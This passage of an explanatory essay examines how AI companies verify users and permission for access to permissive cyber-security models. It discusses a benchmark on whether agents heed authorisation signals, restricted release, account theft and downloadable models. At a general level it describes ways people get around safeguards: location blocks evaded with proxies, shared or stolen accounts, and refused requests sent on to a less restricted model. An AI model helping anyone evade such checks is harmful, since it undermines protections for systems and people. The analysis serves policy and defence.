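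Even a perfect identity check can't establish what someone intends to do. Anthropic didn't know whether the scientists it had blocked were trying to develop a deadly pathogen, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Proof of their profession wouldn't have shown whether they were.

### Proving permission for a particular target

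In security testing, the most useful fact about a request is often whether the target's owner has agreed to it. Breaking into a system without permission is a crime even for a skilled professional with a clean record, while a novice may attack their own server.

Both companies make permission a condition of membership. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to systems that the customer owns or has explicit authority to test. Anthropic requires in-house testers who apply for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But members make these promises when they join, and neither programme's published terms describe a check on each target before the model starts work. A dishonest member could still lie about who owns a server.

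A technical check seems feasible for some targets. Customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider already have to run a command that proves they administer the account they want to link. A similar step could prove that a user controls a website or server before an agent tests it. If the system belongs to a client, the client could complete the step. Public bug bounties are even easier to check because their rules list the permitted targets.

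The agent would then have to obey the result. *SudoBench* (2026) tests whether agents take account of permission information from the software around them, such as a marker that the user hasn't logged in. In an audit of 500 correct refusals, a language model judged that the agent cited this information in 359 (71.8%) and gave unrelated reasons in 50. The other 91 were unclear, perhaps partly because the judge saw only a short extract of some answers. Agents can evidently use such signals, but the audit covered only correct refusals, so it doesn't show how often agents stop unauthorised requests.

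It would be safer to rely on software instead of the model's judgment. The software could block any connection to a system that isn't on a list of approved systems, however persuasive the user is. OpenAI recommends that customers enforce limits of this kind, but someone else would have to control the list to stop a dishonest customer.

This approach is harder to apply to the other professions. A virologist's employer could confirm that a biosafety committee had approved a project, but someone would still have to judge whether a particular question was part of that project. An AI safety researcher may need to request harmful text to find out whether a model will produce it. An institution could vouch for the researcher and keep the results under controlled access, but if they included a guide to smuggling cash, it would be just as harmful if it leaked.

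### Keeping the strongest models for approved organisations

A company can avoid many of these judgments by giving its strongest model to very few customers. In April 2026, Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release. OpenAI responded to similar risks by offering its tools more widely to users who passed its checks.

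Anthropic argues that a restricted release gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers get a comparable model. A short list of customers is also easier to watch. But organisations that aren't on the list go without the model, and they may need help just as badly. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains popular software is unlikely to be among the first 40.

The two companies' policies have since moved closer together. Anthropic now offers Mythos models to verified individuals for defensive work, while OpenAI reserves GPT-6 Cyber for Daybreak Red organisations that receive separate approval. Restricting the newest model and then widening access as defenders catch up seems a reasonable compromise, provided access does widen.

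### Privacy, exclusion and stolen accounts

Honest people who go through verification have to hand over more information than attackers who go elsewhere. Besides identity documents, Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. A security team's data could include details of flaws it hasn't yet fixed. Anthropic exempts some organisations and plans to let eligible ones keep the data in storage they control. Independent researchers have no such option at present.

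Independent researchers also have less access, because neither company lets individuals apply for its more permissive levels. Anthropic accepts small testing firms without a major accreditation, but asks for at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. Daybreak isn't available in every region. In an earlier October version of its terms, Anthropic wrote that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and that it considers whether a government could compel access.

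Verification mistakes can also exclude people. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual Blue members and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which gives some protection against a wrong decision, but an appeal to a person who could change the result would be better.

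An attacker who can't pass the checks might steal the account of someone who has. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key, so tricking a member into revealing a password isn't enough to get in. Anthropic requires similar protection for its higher levels and will extend it to Defense Access on 15 December 2026. These measures make theft harder but don't stop a member from lending or selling access. Monitoring and limits on the number of users make such sharing easier to notice. The need for monitoring is the main argument for retaining data.

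A document check is also harder to evade than a block based on location. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*, users of the covert accounts in Anthropic's biology cases tried to get around such blocks with American proxies, computers that hide a user's location. But a government could probably supply convincing documents.

### Models that anyone can download

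The strongest objection to all these checks is that attackers can avoid them by downloading a model. Cisco Talos says GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have far fewer restrictions, and argues that downloadable models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. On this view, refusals mainly slow defenders, who often have to use approved commercial products.

Anthropic's argument for restricted access is a partial answer, because even a temporary lead gives defenders time to find and fix flaws. But the argument weakens as the lead shrinks. If a downloadable model already does a task well, requiring honest users to prove their identity protects almost nobody.

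Defenders can use downloadable models too. Talos suggests that organisations use a commercial model by default and send only the requests it refuses to a model they control. Nick Biasini of Talos, quoted in IT Brew, advises organisations to record their prompts and responses. A company could then check whether its staff had used the second model properly. An employer knows who its staff are and which systems they may test, so it can often judge this better than a model maker can. This approach works only if the employer is honest and can afford to run a second model.
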